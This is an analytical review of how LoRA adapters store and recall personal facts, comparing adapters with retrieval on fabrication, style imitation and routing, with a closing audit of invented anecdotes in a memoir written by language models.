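An adapter can store more facts in the feed-forward (MLP) layers than in the attention layers. With almost the same number of weights, the feed-forward adapter stored about 50% more than the attention adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored more than four times as much per weight (2.27 bits against 0.53). Tan and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward adapter changes the hidden state at a token directly, whereas an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier tokens.

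The base model's knowledge did not increase how much the adapter could store. On a model with random weights, a rank-16 adapter at first stored 0.71 bits per weight, because the model's outputs were too small to make any token more than about 2% likely. When the researchers added one trainable number to rescale the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per weight. With the same addition, the adapter stored 2.96 bits per weight on the pretrained model.

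### From bits to facts

A rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million weights. At about 2 bits per weight, its limit is about 2.3 million bits. In Tan and colleagues' run, the adapter stored 51% of the information in 6,400 sequences of 704 bits each, which is also about 2.3 million bits. The true limit may be somewhat higher, since the amount stored was still rising when training stopped.

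A ten-digit phone number carries log₂ 10¹⁰, or 33.2 bits, so 2.3 million bits would hold about 69,000 phone numbers. If each fact is a choice among 200 countries, it takes 7.6 bits, and the same capacity would hold about 300,000 facts. Both estimates assume that linking each answer to the right name takes no additional bits.

Usable recall is much lower, partly because reaching the ceiling takes so much training. The run made 16,000 updates with 64 sequences each, or 160 passes over the data. An adapter could also store half the bits but recite no sequence in full, because it holds only half of each one. Too much data can even reduce measurable storage to zero. A rank-1 adapter on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 54% of the information in 3,200 sequences, but no measurable amount when trained on 6,400.

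A second experiment is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues planted 36 invented eight-digit identifiers among 2,000 training examples and trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes. Each identifier contains 26.4 bits of information. The last column converts the missing bits into a rough probability of sampling the whole identifier from the model.

| Appearances in the training data | Bits stored | Chance of the right identifier |
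|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

These failures occurred because the adapter was trained too little on each identifier, not because it lacked capacity. Together the identifiers carry about 950 bits, and an adapter of this size, with 2.2 million weights, should hold more than 4 million bits.

A town is easier to learn than eight digits. A two-digit code carries 6.6 bits, and the adapter retained 5.4 of them after four appearances and nearly all after 16. A dozen mentions of Leeds should be enough by that standard, although each planted code appeared as the answer to the same direct question, while Ines mentions Leeds in passing when she complains about stairs or arranges a visit.

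When Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, it stored none of the codes. The model almost never produced a correct code by chance, so there was almost nothing to reward.

### Phone books and altered facts

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested storage with facts instead of random tokens. Their PhoneBook test pairs invented names with phone numbers and counts an answer as correct only if every character matches. They also used CounterFact, an older test that teaches a model statements that contradict what it knows, such as that Paris is in Italy. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of facts.

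Adapters with higher ranks stored more facts, but each increase in rank added fewer than the last. At a fixed rank, recall held up until the facts reached a certain volume, then fell sharply. At lower ranks, the drop came at a smaller volume. Back and colleagues conclude that every adapter has a finite capacity set by its rank.

Their limit differs from Tan and colleagues' ceiling, however. By Tan and colleagues' estimate, a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million weights, so a rank-2 adapter has about 5 million and should hold around 10 million bits. Even if all 20,000 tokens were picked at random from a vocabulary of 150,000, the facts would contain less than 350,000 bits. Tan and colleagues did not test models this large, but the difference is nearly thirtyfold.

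Limited training time is a more likely cause than limited capacity. Back and colleagues gave every adapter 1,500 updates of eight examples each, however many facts it had to learn, so doubling the number of facts halved the training on each one. On the same Llama model, Pletenev and colleagues' rank-1 adapter, trained at a high learning rate, learned nearly all of 3,000 facts. Adding facts the model already knew to the training data cut that share by about half, which they also attributed to slower learning rather than a lack of capacity.

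The two groups also disagree about which rank stores the most per weight. For each adapter, Back and colleagues divided the size of the largest set of facts it could recall well by its number of weights, and found that this ratio peaked at low ranks, often around 4. Tan and colleagues found that storage per weight rose from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. The short training may explain some of the disagreement. The size of the test may explain more, because once an adapter can recall all 20,000 tokens, extra weights can only lower its ratio.

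Back and colleagues found that adapters on feed-forward layers beat those on attention layers in every setting they tried. Adapters on the first half of Llama's layers generally did better than those on the second half, although some of these partial placements failed to train at low ranks.

### Rewriting documents as questions and answers

Back and colleagues found that the form of the training text matters, as expected if practice is the bottleneck. They wrote 30 questions about the introduction of each of 15 recent machine-learning papers. They trained rank-16 adapters either on the original introductions or on versions that GPT-4.1 had rewritten as questions and answers, summaries or paraphrases. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

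| Training text for each paper | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original introduction | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 40 questions and answers | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 40 questions and answers, 8 summaries | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| All of these, the original and 4 paraphrases | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Questions and answers were the best single format and gave the largest gain per token of training text. Part of the advantage may arise because the test also consists of questions. This does not count against the format for a chatbot, whose users will also ask questions. Questions written by GPT-4.1 produced better adapters than questions written by the smaller models themselves.

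For Ines, a developer could turn the message about the stairs into the question "Where did Ines move in the spring of 2023?" with the answer "Leeds", and do the same for the other messages that mention the move. This should help with Sheffield. It won't help with the brother, and it may make things worse if the imitation argument is right.

A larger base model helped less steadily. Back and colleagues trained adapters on five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Scores rose clearly from 0.6 to 1.7 billion and again from 8 to 14 billion, but hardly at all in between. They tuned the learning rate and number of updates for each model, but for four of the five the best learning rate was the highest they tried, so a wider search might have changed this pattern.

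### Splitting the facts over several adapters

Several small adapters might hold more facts than one large adapter if each learns its own share. Back and colleagues tested this on a phone book of 64,000 tokens. They trained one rank-32 adapter on all of it and eight rank-4 adapters, with the same total number of weights, on an eighth each. The small adapters did far better than the large one when the researchers always switched on the right one.

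The comparison favours splitting in two ways. The researchers list 1,500 updates as the setting for this test. If each small adapter received that many, it trained on each of its phone numbers eight times as much as the large adapter did. The test also left out routing, the step in which a real system chooses which adapter to use.

Choosing among separate adapters, or routing, undid the gain. Back and colleagues trained one adapter for each of the 15 papers and chose among them by comparing embedding vectors, much as retrieval software chooses passages. This did worse than a single adapter trained on all 15. On questions about long stories, a single adapter on Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.1 for word overlap with the reference answers, while the routed adapters scored 20.0. Three other routing methods did no better overall.

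Suppose the developer trains one adapter for each year of Ines's messages, and the software sends the question about her move to the 2022 adapter. That adapter was not trained on any messages about Leeds, so although her messages contain the answer, the adapter is in the same position as with the question about her brother.

Merging the top three candidates into one adapter reduces this risk. With TIES, a merging method that drops small changes and resolves conflicts between large ones, the score on the papers test returned to about the single adapter's level. But merging itself also does harm. When Back and colleagues merged only adapters they knew to be relevant, scores fell with each one they added.

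### One uncertain token

An adapter may hold most of a fact and still get it wrong. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied exact recall, in which a model has to reproduce a text word for word. They first measured how far an adapter lowers the average loss per token (−ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token). Across many ranks r and text lengths ℓ, one formula fitted the results:

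loss reduction = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

C, α and β are positive constants that depend on the model and the kind of text, and b is an offset. If α were 0.5, quadrupling the rank would double the first term. The formula fit the results closely for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B (R² above 0.98), both on phone numbers and on long texts with any share of random tokens. The researchers left out runs with a final loss of 0.69 or less, so the formula applies to texts that the adapter has not yet learned well.

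The value 0.69 comes from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so a correct token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable. The model is then certain to produce it, provided that the text so far is right. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Below 0.5, the model can still produce the correct token, but only if no other token is more probable.

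The average loss can hide a token on the wrong side of this line. Take an answer of ten tokens, in which the model gives nine correct tokens a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.3:

average loss = (9 × 0.010 + 1.204) / 10 ≈ 0.13

This average is far below 0.69, so a developer watching it would conclude that the model had learned the answer. But if a wrong token has a probability of 0.4 at the weak position, greedy decoding picks it. Later tokens can then be wrong too, because their 0.99 probabilities were computed with the correct earlier tokens as context. If the software samples instead, the chance of getting all ten tokens right is 0.99⁹ × 0.3, or 27%.

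"Sheffield" fits this pattern. In "She moved to Leeds in April", most of the words are easy for any model of English to predict, and the town's name carries nearly all the new information. An adapter can therefore reach a low average loss on Ines's messages without reliably predicting the town. If the model generates "Sheffield", it may go on to describe a flat there.

Xu and colleagues found such weak points in long random texts. Some tokens stayed below 0.5 even at high ranks, and the position of the first such token closely predicted where the model first went wrong (rank correlation 0.91). The 153rd token alone accounted for 28% of all first errors.

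### Training only the weak tokens

Ordinary training keeps optimizing tokens that the model already gets right. Xu and colleagues propose MemFT, which focuses training on the remaining tokens. Its simple version ignores every token with a loss below 0.69. A second version also concentrates on the tokens around the first error and introduces the training examples gradually. The table shows the share of phone numbers recalled exactly, averaged over phone books of eight sizes.

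| Model and training | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 0.5% | 18.7% | 37.8% | 59.3% |
| Llama, simple MemFT | 1.0% | 31.4% | 61.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama, second version | 1.8% | 34.0% | 70.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, ordinary | 2.3% | 37.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Qwen, simple MemFT | 5.8% | 36.2% | 86.1% | 100% |
| Qwen, second version | 8.5% | 37.8% | 86.5% | 100% |

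The gains are large for Llama and mostly small for Qwen, but the two models' tasks differed. Llama packs several digits into one token, so the largest phone book held about 8,000 numbers for Llama and 3,200 for Qwen. A given rank also means a smaller adapter here than in Back and colleagues' tests, because these adapters covered a single layer.

Qwen gained the most on long random texts, where simple MemFT raised the share of correct tokens from 40% to 91% at rank 64. Xu and colleagues write that both versions consistently beat ordinary training, but in their results for Llama, the second version did worse than ordinary training on long texts at every rank from 10 upwards. At rank 16, it scored 81% against 95% for ordinary training.

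Adapters trained with MemFT could sometimes apply a learned rule to new inputs. After training on examples of the rule 3x + 5y + 7, a rank-16 adapter gave the right result for 54 of 100 unseen pairs of numbers, compared with 41 after ordinary training. Xu and colleagues did not test how MemFT affects older facts or refusals. These effects matter because Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm comes from learning unknown facts, and MemFT focuses training on the tokens that the model finds hardest.

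### When a stored fact goes out of date

If Ines lived in Sheffield before she moved, her messages contain both towns, and the adapter may have stored both correctly. *Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested facts that change in this way. An adapter on Qwen2.5-3B recalled 92 of 100 invented personal facts with no record of them in the prompt. The researchers then paired a question about the time before a change with one about the time after it, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right.

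The adapters got none of 62 pairs right when tested with a gap between the change and the question that was not in the training data. The same base model got 59 right when the prompt contained the full dated history, and all 62 when software retrieved four dated records. In earlier tests, at times used in training, an adapter gave the new value a higher probability than the old one on 95% of questions about the period after a change. Those tests were easier because the times were familiar and the adapter only had to rank the right answer above one alternative, not produce it.

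In Siavoshian and colleagues' unusual design, the question contains no date, and the adapter receives the current time as a set of numbers that rescale its hidden states. A chatbot that reads "in the spring of 2023" in a question has more information about the date. In an earlier comparison, the adapters also beat retrieval on plain recall, scoring about 98% against 62% by literal text match. But the adapter was weak at choosing between two stored values.

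In another design, Siavoshian and colleagues gave each fact its own removable unit, which makes selected facts easier to delete than with a shared adapter. Removing the units for one set of facts cut recall of that set from 98% to 1%, while recall of the rest stayed at 97%. A developer could use this to delete a particular memory if Ines asked.

### Training until the loss is almost zero

Li, Consul and colleagues (2024) argue in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* that models get facts wrong because developers stop training too early. Training usually passes over the data about once, which leaves the loss well above zero and several similar answers probable. After about 100 passes, the loss on a fact is close to zero and the right answer has nearly all the probability.

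The paper presents Lamini's own method and model, and all twelve authors worked at the company, whose documentation Porwal and colleagues used in their test. *Getting the Facts Right*, a summary published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that Ng invested in Lamini.

Li and colleagues trained a rank-32 adapter on Llama 3 8B to answer questions whose answers they had replaced with random 32-character strings, to show that capacity is no obstacle. After 100 passes, its loss was near zero, as it was for true answers. Training a whole model this way would take about 100 times the usual computation, so their design, Lamini-1, spreads the facts over a million small adapters called memory experts. For each question, an index selects a few of them, perhaps 32, and training changes only those.

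This agrees with the other evidence on one point, that long training can make an adapter store a chosen fact exactly. Some of the wider claims are weaker. Li and colleagues say that 2 billion added weights could store at least a billion facts. Tan and colleagues' figure of 2 to 3.4 bits per weight would leave 4 to 7 bits for each fact, too few to identify one of 200 countries. The same weights would hold only about 24 to 41 million of the random strings.

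They also report that answers to unrelated questions were mostly unchanged, and give a handful of examples. Pletenev and colleagues, however, found thousands of changes when they retested 21,036 questions. Lamini-1 also depends on its index to find the right experts, and the paper gives no results for reworded questions. Back and colleagues' experience with routing suggests that rewording could cause errors.

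The paper does not test whether a model abstains when it has no stored answer, but it includes a relevant example. Two tuned models were asked how many ribs men have compared with women, a question that neither had trained on and that the base model had got wrong. Most men and women have the same number. One tuned model said men have 2.3 to 3.4 more, citing a study in the *Journal of Anatomy*. The other said men have 14 and women have 12, and credited the figures to a dental research institute.

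Li and colleagues accept part of this limit. They note that a model cannot know a random product code that appears only in the test set, and they describe their result as banishing "specific targeted hallucinations". For Ines's chatbot, the target could be Leeds. Even if the model had zero loss on every message she wrote, that would not constrain its answer to a question about her brother, and the index would select experts for that question as it does for any other.

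## Fifty synthetic users: an adapter against retrieval

To test how much a searchable record helps, Deng gave an adapter and a retrieval system the life stories of the same 50 synthetic users and asked both the same questions.

### The users and the questions

A Claude model wrote the life stories, each about 3,000 characters long. For every user, Deng trained a separate LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each adapter had rank 128 and changed only the attention layers. Training made 20 passes over about 12 questions and answers about the user, and the loss was almost zero by the end.

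The retrieval system used the same base model without an adapter. The model received five retrieved passages and an instruction to reply "no, we have not discussed that" if the passages were not relevant.

Each user had 12 questions, six about things in the story and six about plausible things missing from it. That makes 300 presence questions and 300 absence questions. Deng describes them all as yes/no questions, but two of them are "Where did Margaret get her BFA?" and "What city does this person currently live in?" It is therefore unclear how many absence questions presupposed the missing fact and were harder to decline as a result.

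Deng had preregistered a prediction that the adapter would answer at least 60% of the absence questions correctly and retrieval at most 35%, but the result was the reverse.

| System | Presence questions right | Absence questions right | Average of the two rates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no life story | 10 (3.3%) | 29 (9.7%) | 6.5% | 0.050 |
| Adapter | 169 (56.3%) | 26 (8.7%) | 32.5% | 0.150 |
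| Adapter with an instruction to abstain | 126 (42.0%) | 160 (53.3%) | 47.7% | 0.470 |
| Retrieval with an instruction to abstain | 106 (35.3%) | 297 (99.0%) | 67.2% | 0.521 |

The counts are Deng's percentages multiplied by 300. F1 here is 2pa/(p + a), the harmonic mean of the presence rate p and the absence rate a.

### How retrieval avoided inventing

Retrieval led the plain adapter by 90 points on absence questions, but about half of that gap came from the prompt. When Deng gave the adapter an instruction to abstain, it got 134 more absence questions right but 43 fewer presence questions right. Deng attributes the remaining 45.7 points to retrieval itself.

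That split is only approximate because the two instructions differed. The retrieval system had to judge whether its passages were relevant, while the adapter had to judge whether it was sure and was also told not to make up a memory. The table has no row for retrieval without an instruction, so it doesn't show how often the model would have invented an answer from five irrelevant passages if it hadn't been told to decline.

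Retrieval was weak on presence questions, missing 194 of 300. The search is unlikely to be the cause. A story of 3,000 characters is about 750 tokens of English, or three passages, so a search that returns five passages would normally return the whole story. The model probably had the answer in its prompt and still replied that the subject had not come up. If so, retrieval avoided inventions partly by declining to answer too often. Four years of Ines's messages would fill thousands of passages, so the search could also miss the right one, which this test barely tests for.

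The better system therefore depends on how often people ask about things that aren't in the record. If s is the share of such questions, the two systems give equally many right answers when

0.563(1 − s) + 0.087s = 0.353(1 − s) + 0.990s

which gives s ≈ 0.19. The plain adapter gives more right answers only if fewer than about one question in five has no answer in the record. Even below that point, a developer might prefer retrieval, since a made-up brother can do more harm than a needless "we have not discussed that".

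In the table, retrieval beats the adapter with the instruction by only 5 points on F1 but by almost 20 on the plain average. A program that declined every question would average 50%, better than either adapter, but its F1 would be zero. Deng's summary of the study lists retrieval as the better system for factual presence, citing its F1, although the plain adapter got 63 more presence questions right.

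### Did training cause the inventions?

The base model in the first row of the table, which had no adapter and no life story, got 29 absence questions right. The plain adapter got 26, so training barely changed the score. This complicates the usual reading of the study, because Deng's result shows an adapter that never learned to abstain rather than one that lost the ability. Pletenev and colleagues' training did remove a habit of declining that their base model already had.

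The prompt may also have encouraged invention. When it did not include the instruction to abstain, the adapter's prompt described it as an assistant "who knows the user from prior conversations". A model given this description is less likely to reply that it knows nothing about the user.

Scoring is another possible cause. Deng writes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the free-text answers, but also that absence questions were scored by exact match. An exact match would reject a sensible refusal in other words, such as "I don't have that information". The instruction to abstain supplies the accepted sentence, so some of the 134 questions gained with it may reflect matching wording rather than fewer inventions. Running the base model with the instruction but without any life story would have helped to settle this. It would probably have declined almost everything, and the gap between its result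 and the adapter's 160 would have measured how much the adapter pushes a model to answer.

Deng's main explanation is that the adapter was trained only on questions with answers. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, tested training data that also contains questions without answers. They trained rank-64 adapters on Qwen3.5-9B for eight users of HaluMem, a collection of long synthetic dialogues. For each fact in a user's record, a model wrote three kinds of training example: the fact in several wordings, a false version with a correction, and questions about details the user never gave, answered with a refusal.

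They also compared two ways of training on these examples. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the adapter to reproduce the written answers. In on-policy self-distillation, the adapter wrote its own answer without the user's record in the prompt. Training then moved its token probabilities towards those the base model gave the same words with the record in its prompt.

| System | Basic facts right (311 questions) | Unrecorded details right (339 questions) | All questions right (1,438) |
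|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, ordinary fine-tuning | 9.0% | 88.8% | 36.9% |
| Adapter, self-distillation | 54.3% | 81.7% | 59.9% |
| Retrieval | 33.8% | 89.1% | 47.8% |

When the training data included refusals, both adapters scored almost as well as retrieval on questions about details the users had never given. When Fang and colleagues removed the refusals, the score on these questions fell from 88% to 1%. This is strong evidence that the training examples, rather than the adapter itself, caused most of Deng's 8.7%.

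The ordinary adapter's tendency to decline came with poor recall, however, and it got only 9% of basic facts right. Self-distillation avoided most of that loss. Its adapter also continued to decline questions about unrecorded details as more sessions were added. It scored 88.1% on them after 100 further sessions, although by then it had lost much of its factual recall. This test also had scoring errors, as about a fifth of the answers that the judge marked as inventions on these questions were valid refusals.

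The habit may not extend far beyond the kind of question used in training. On LoCoMo, a second set of long conversations, both adapters and text-based systems got only 2.5% to 10.6% of the unanswerable questions right, so retrieval shouldn't be expected to match its 99% from Deng's test everywhere.

### What the adapter gained in style

An adapter that invents facts might still be worth using if it made the chatbot sound like Ines. Deng tested style on 50 authors from WritingPrompts, a collection of short fiction, using new adapters trained on up to 50 stories by each author. Deng then removed the last 100 characters from five other stories by each author and measured the probability each system gave to the real ending.

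| System | Average log-probability per token | Gain over no history |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no history | −3.455 | |
| Retrieval | −3.395 | 0.060 |
| All the author's stories in the prompt | −3.379 | 0.076 |
| Adapter | −2.982 | 0.473 |

The adapter beat retrieval by 0.413 nats per token, making each token of the true ending about 1.5 times as probable (e^0.413) on a geometric average. It did better on 240 of the 250 endings. Retrieved stories by the same author hardly helped, probably because the model had to write new sentences and could not copy from the stories.

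Some of this gain may come from learning the general style of this kind of short fiction, which an adapter trained on a different author would also learn. Blind comparisons of the two systems' endings gave a weaker result. In 750 comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the adapter's ending 57% of the time and retrieval's 38%, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the adapter more strongly, but Amazon's Nova Premier favoured retrieval by 54% to 46%. Deng also judged 30 pairs and chose the adapter in 23 of 29 decisions. On the same 30 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split evenly and agreed with Deng about as often as expected by chance.

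An earlier experiment on one real speaker found a similar modest preference. Vyborov, Osypenko and Sotnyk (2024), in *Exploring Fact Memorization and Style Imitation in LLMs Using QLoRA*, trained adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about a day of interviews with Elon Musk. After one pass over half the material, a judge model rated the adapter's replies closer to Musk's style in 196 of 338 comparisons. After two passes over all of it, the count was 197. The team expected facts to need more capacity and repetition, and recommended retrieval for facts that a speaker mentions only once.

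These results suggest that a developer could use an adapter for Ines's voice and retrieval for her facts. They don't show that an adapter must become more likely to invent facts when it learns a style. Deng's style adapters had rank 64 and were trained for three passes over stories, while the adapters in the fact test had rank 128 and were trained for 20 passes over questions and answers. Nobody tested how the story adapters answered questions about facts missing from an author's life, or whether the fact adapters imitated anyone's voice.

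### The same tests on Llama

Deng repeated both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same settings, and the gain in style vanished. The adapter's lead over retrieval was 0.003 per token, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.016 to 0.021. Llama was already better than Qwen at predicting the stories, so there was less room for improvement, and Deng did not tune the settings for Llama.

The problem with absence questions was worse on Llama. The plain adapter answered 9 of 300 correctly, and retrieval answered 290. The instruction to abstain had added 134 correct answers on Qwen but added only about 44 on Llama, which brought the adapter to about 53. With instructions, the gap between the two systems widened from 45.7 points on Qwen to 79.0 on Llama.

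Deng suggests that Llama's heavier training after pretraining may be responsible, and calls this an "alignment tax", but acknowledges that the two models also differ in size, tokenizer and pretraining data. A simpler possibility is that the adapter affected Llama more strongly. Llama recalled more facts with it, answering 69.0% of presence questions correctly against Qwen's 56.3%. Llama's F1 of 0.278 with the instruction added implies that it still answered about 65% of them correctly. The same instruction lowered Qwen's accuracy by 14 points. So Llama kept answering after the instruction was added, whether or not it had learned a relevant fact.

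### Switching off part of the adapter

To find where the adapters had stored what they learned, Deng measured the size of the correction (a/r)BA that each of the 50 Qwen adapters added to each attention matrix. Attention uses four kinds of matrix. Query weights help determine which earlier tokens a token draws information from, key weights help determine which later tokens draw on it, value weights determine what information it passes on, and output weights combine the results. Nine of the ten largest corrections were to query weights in layers 21 to 35 of the 36-layer model.

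Models whose adapters had larger corrections in this band answered more factual questions correctly (correlation +0.41) but fewer absence questions (−0.49). Deng then removed the corrections to chosen matrices by setting A to zero, and asked the questions again.

| Part switched off | Absence questions right | Presence questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Query weights, layers 21 to 35 | +33.0 points | −19.7 points |
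| Value weights, layers 21 to 35 | +18.7 points | −12.0 points |
| Query weights, layers 5 to 19 | −3.0 points | +2.0 points |

Removing the later query corrections raised the absence score from 40.3% to 73.3% but lowered the presence score from 42.0% to 22.3%. Deng concludes that the same weights hold the facts and produce the confabulations.

The size of the corrections does not explain the difference between early and late layers. Deng's averages imply that the query corrections have a mean size of at least 0.63 outside the band and at most 0.73 inside it, yet removing the early ones changed little. The later layers seem to matter. The value weights in those layers also have more than half the effect, so the effect isn't specific to queries.

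The role of these weights is less certain. Deng argues that damage alone would have lowered both scores. But a model that falls back on its instruction and declines more often will also get more absence questions right and fewer presence questions right, whatever the removed weights contained. The test shows that the later corrections make the model answer questions about the user, but not that it has a separate mechanism for inventing facts.

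Switching off these weights is a worse repair than the instruction to abstain. It gained about 99 correct answers on absence questions and lost 59 on presence questions, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, whereas the instruction gained 134 and lost 43, or 3.1 to 1. Before the intervention, accuracy on absence questions was 13 points lower than in the main test, where the adapter with the instruction got 53.3% right. Deng had retrained most of the adapters between the two tests, so the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

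### Why an attention-only adapter could learn facts

Deng's adapters changed only the attention layers, but models using them still answered more than half of the presence questions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a model learned just 1% of its new facts when only those layers were trained.

The most obvious difference is the amount to learn. That model was trained on 8,000 unknown facts at once, while each of Deng's adapters was trained on about a dozen pairs. An adapter of this shape takes up 361 megabytes, or roughly 90 million weights at four bytes each, which is more than 7 million weights per pair. Attention layers store less per weight than feed-forward layers, but capacity can hardly have been a limit. Deng's learning rate was also four times as high, although rates for LoRA and direct training are not strictly comparable. The 1% may apply only to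 the smallest model, since training all the attention weights of two larger ones apparently taught them enough new facts to cause forgetting.

Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, likewise reports that adapters for single users recall a handful of facts almost perfectly but do worse on questions that require reasoning. For example, working out where a user should go for a heart check-up requires connecting the name of her cardiologist to the clinic where that doctor works. Li attributes the weaker performance to the adapter learning a fixed link from a question to its answer.

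Deng's presence questions asked, in different words, about facts that the adapters had learned as questions and answers, so a fixed link would suit them. The retrieval system had only the life story to read, so some of the adapter's lead on these questions may come from the form of its training data. Ines's messages contain no such questions and answers, and a developer would have to write them.

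### Choosing a system from the question

The adapter was better on presence questions and retrieval was better on absence questions, so a developer could run both and choose between their answers. Deng compared several ways of choosing, training the classifiers on 30 users and testing them on the other 20, with 240 questions.

Three methods relied on the language model. The first measured how evenly each system spread probability over the possible next tokens. The second had the model assess whether its own answer was true. The third drew five answers from each system and chose the system whose answers agreed more often. Two other methods used only the words of the question. They followed Adaptive-RAG, which *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG* (2026) describes as using a classifier trained to choose among three retrieval strategies based on the question's complexity.

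| Method of choosing | F1 on Qwen | F1 on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Always the adapter | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| Always retrieval | 0.479 | 0.459 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.579 | 0.569 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.491 | 0.078 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.479 | 0.690 |
| Word counts in the question | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| DistilBERT, a small text classifier | 0.660 | 0.718 |

The text classifiers scored highest on both models. On Llama, the model's confidence in the adapter's answers was so high that selecting by confidence chose them for 238 of 240 questions. Deng concludes that choosing a system is a question-classification problem and that the model's confidence is the wrong signal.

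The basic problem with this conclusion is that "What is her brother's name?" reads the same whether or not Ines ever mentioned a brother in her messages. A classifier that sees only the question must treat both cases alike. Deng's classifiers could still tell presence from absence questions 85% to 89% of the time, but only because the two kinds of machine-written questions were worded differently enough for even simple word counts to separate them. Real users' questions may not differ in this way.

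Fang and colleagues found much less benefit on their own questions. Always picking whichever of their two systems was right would have raised accuracy from 59.9% to 69.3%, but a classifier based on the question and its similarity to the stored record gained at most 0.9 points. They also measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to a fixed refusal sentence. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions well (an AUC of 0.918), but was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.516, where chance is 0.5). Checking the adapter's answer against the text record, and answering again from that record when the check found no support, gained 6.2 points.

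Results from other retrieval systems are mixed. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a retrieval system in commercial use, the best classifier based on question text raised a quality score only from about 4.26 to 4.27, and most of the more elaborate classifiers lowered it. Deciding after an initial search worked much better. *Beyond the Query* (2026), however, found that adding signals from the search gave no reliable advantage over using the question alone. Both papers concern how much to search, not whether to trust an adapter, so they bear on Deng's result only indirectly.

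Ines's chatbot can still route some requests by type. It can send a request for a birthday greeting in her voice to the adapter, and a question about her life to retrieval. But the software can't tell from the wording which questions about her life have answers.

### Machine-written users and real reviewers

The synthetic users are more alike than 50 real people would be. Of the 27 hobbies among the users in the routing test, 20 appeared in both the training and test groups. Two users each owned a 1959 Blue Note pressing of John Coltrane's *Giant Steps*, although Atlantic Records released the album. Deng considers this a flaw in realism that doesn't affect the scores. The greater concern is that a model wrote clean stories with clear facts to ask about, whereas a real person's messages contain jokes, half-finished plans and contradictions.

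Deng's only test of adapters on real people's data used LaMP-3, a set of product reviews in which a model has to predict how many stars, from one to five, a user gave. Adapters trained on each of 50 users' earlier reviews got 31.5% right, whereas answering "5" every time would have scored 59.5%.

In 41 of 200 cases the adapter didn't reply with a bare number. Some replies used the wrong format, such as "4/5", while others ignored the question and continued in the style of a review. Deng then restricted the output to the digits 1 to 5 and reports that accuracy rose from 31.5% to 100%, which would mean that all the errors came from not following instructions.

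That explanation does not fit the other figures. The remaining 159 replies were already bare digits, so the restriction should have left them unchanged. Only 63 replies were right, even counting loosely written ratings. If the restriction had corrected all 41 badly formatted replies, the total still could not have exceeded 104 of 200, or 52%. The two accuracy figures probably measure different things. On a second set of 200 questions from the same users, the restriction raised accuracy from 41% to 60%, about the same as answering five every time. The best of eight other training recipes reached 66%.

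LaMP-3 tests whether an adapter can predict a person's taste in products they have not reviewed, which is harder than recalling a stated fact. It contains no absence questions, so it cannot be used to check the finding that adapters invent more than retrieval does. That finding comes from the tests on synthetic users, which a single author ran on two base models.

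## An audit of 366 machine-written memories

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examined a book of 366 first-person anecdotes about Renze's life, one for each day of a leap year, written by language models. These were large general models that had not been fine-tuned on her writing. The audit is still relevant to Ines Falk's chatbot because it measures invented relationships and events about a real person, and part of it compares one model with and without passages from Renze's records.

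### How the book came about

Renze is a writer, speaker and early employee of the note-taking company Evernote. In July and August 2025 she used ChatGPT to draft a gift book. She gave OpenAI's models a template, two sample entries containing facts about her, and a list of quotations. For each quotation, the models wrote about 540 words built around one memory and a lesson.

The models did not receive her memoirs or her other records. They may have had more information about her from pretraining or from earlier in the conversations. One conversation is titled "Bio-based Anecdote Generation", so a biography may have been in the prompt at some point, but Renze could not determine what else the models had.

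In July 2026 an auditor built on Claude models compared the central scene of every entry with two memoirs, a 353,000-word collection of Renze's articles and talks, and several smaller sources. Renze excluded the original calendar and the ChatGPT conversations because they would only have confirmed their own contents.

### Four verdicts

The auditor gave each scene one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
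|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | A record confirms the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The setting or person is real, but the scene is invented | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records connects to the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The entry states something false about her life | 19 | 5.2% |

For Ines, a Weak scene might take place in her real flat in Leeds but include a quarrel with a neighbour that isn't in any message. An Unverified scene might have her learn patience from an old fisherman on a pier.

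Renze counts every day not marked Verified as a verification failure, which gives 354 of 366, or 96.7%. She calls only the 19 Contradicted days "fabricated". So the records show that about one scene in twenty is false and leave most of the others unproven.

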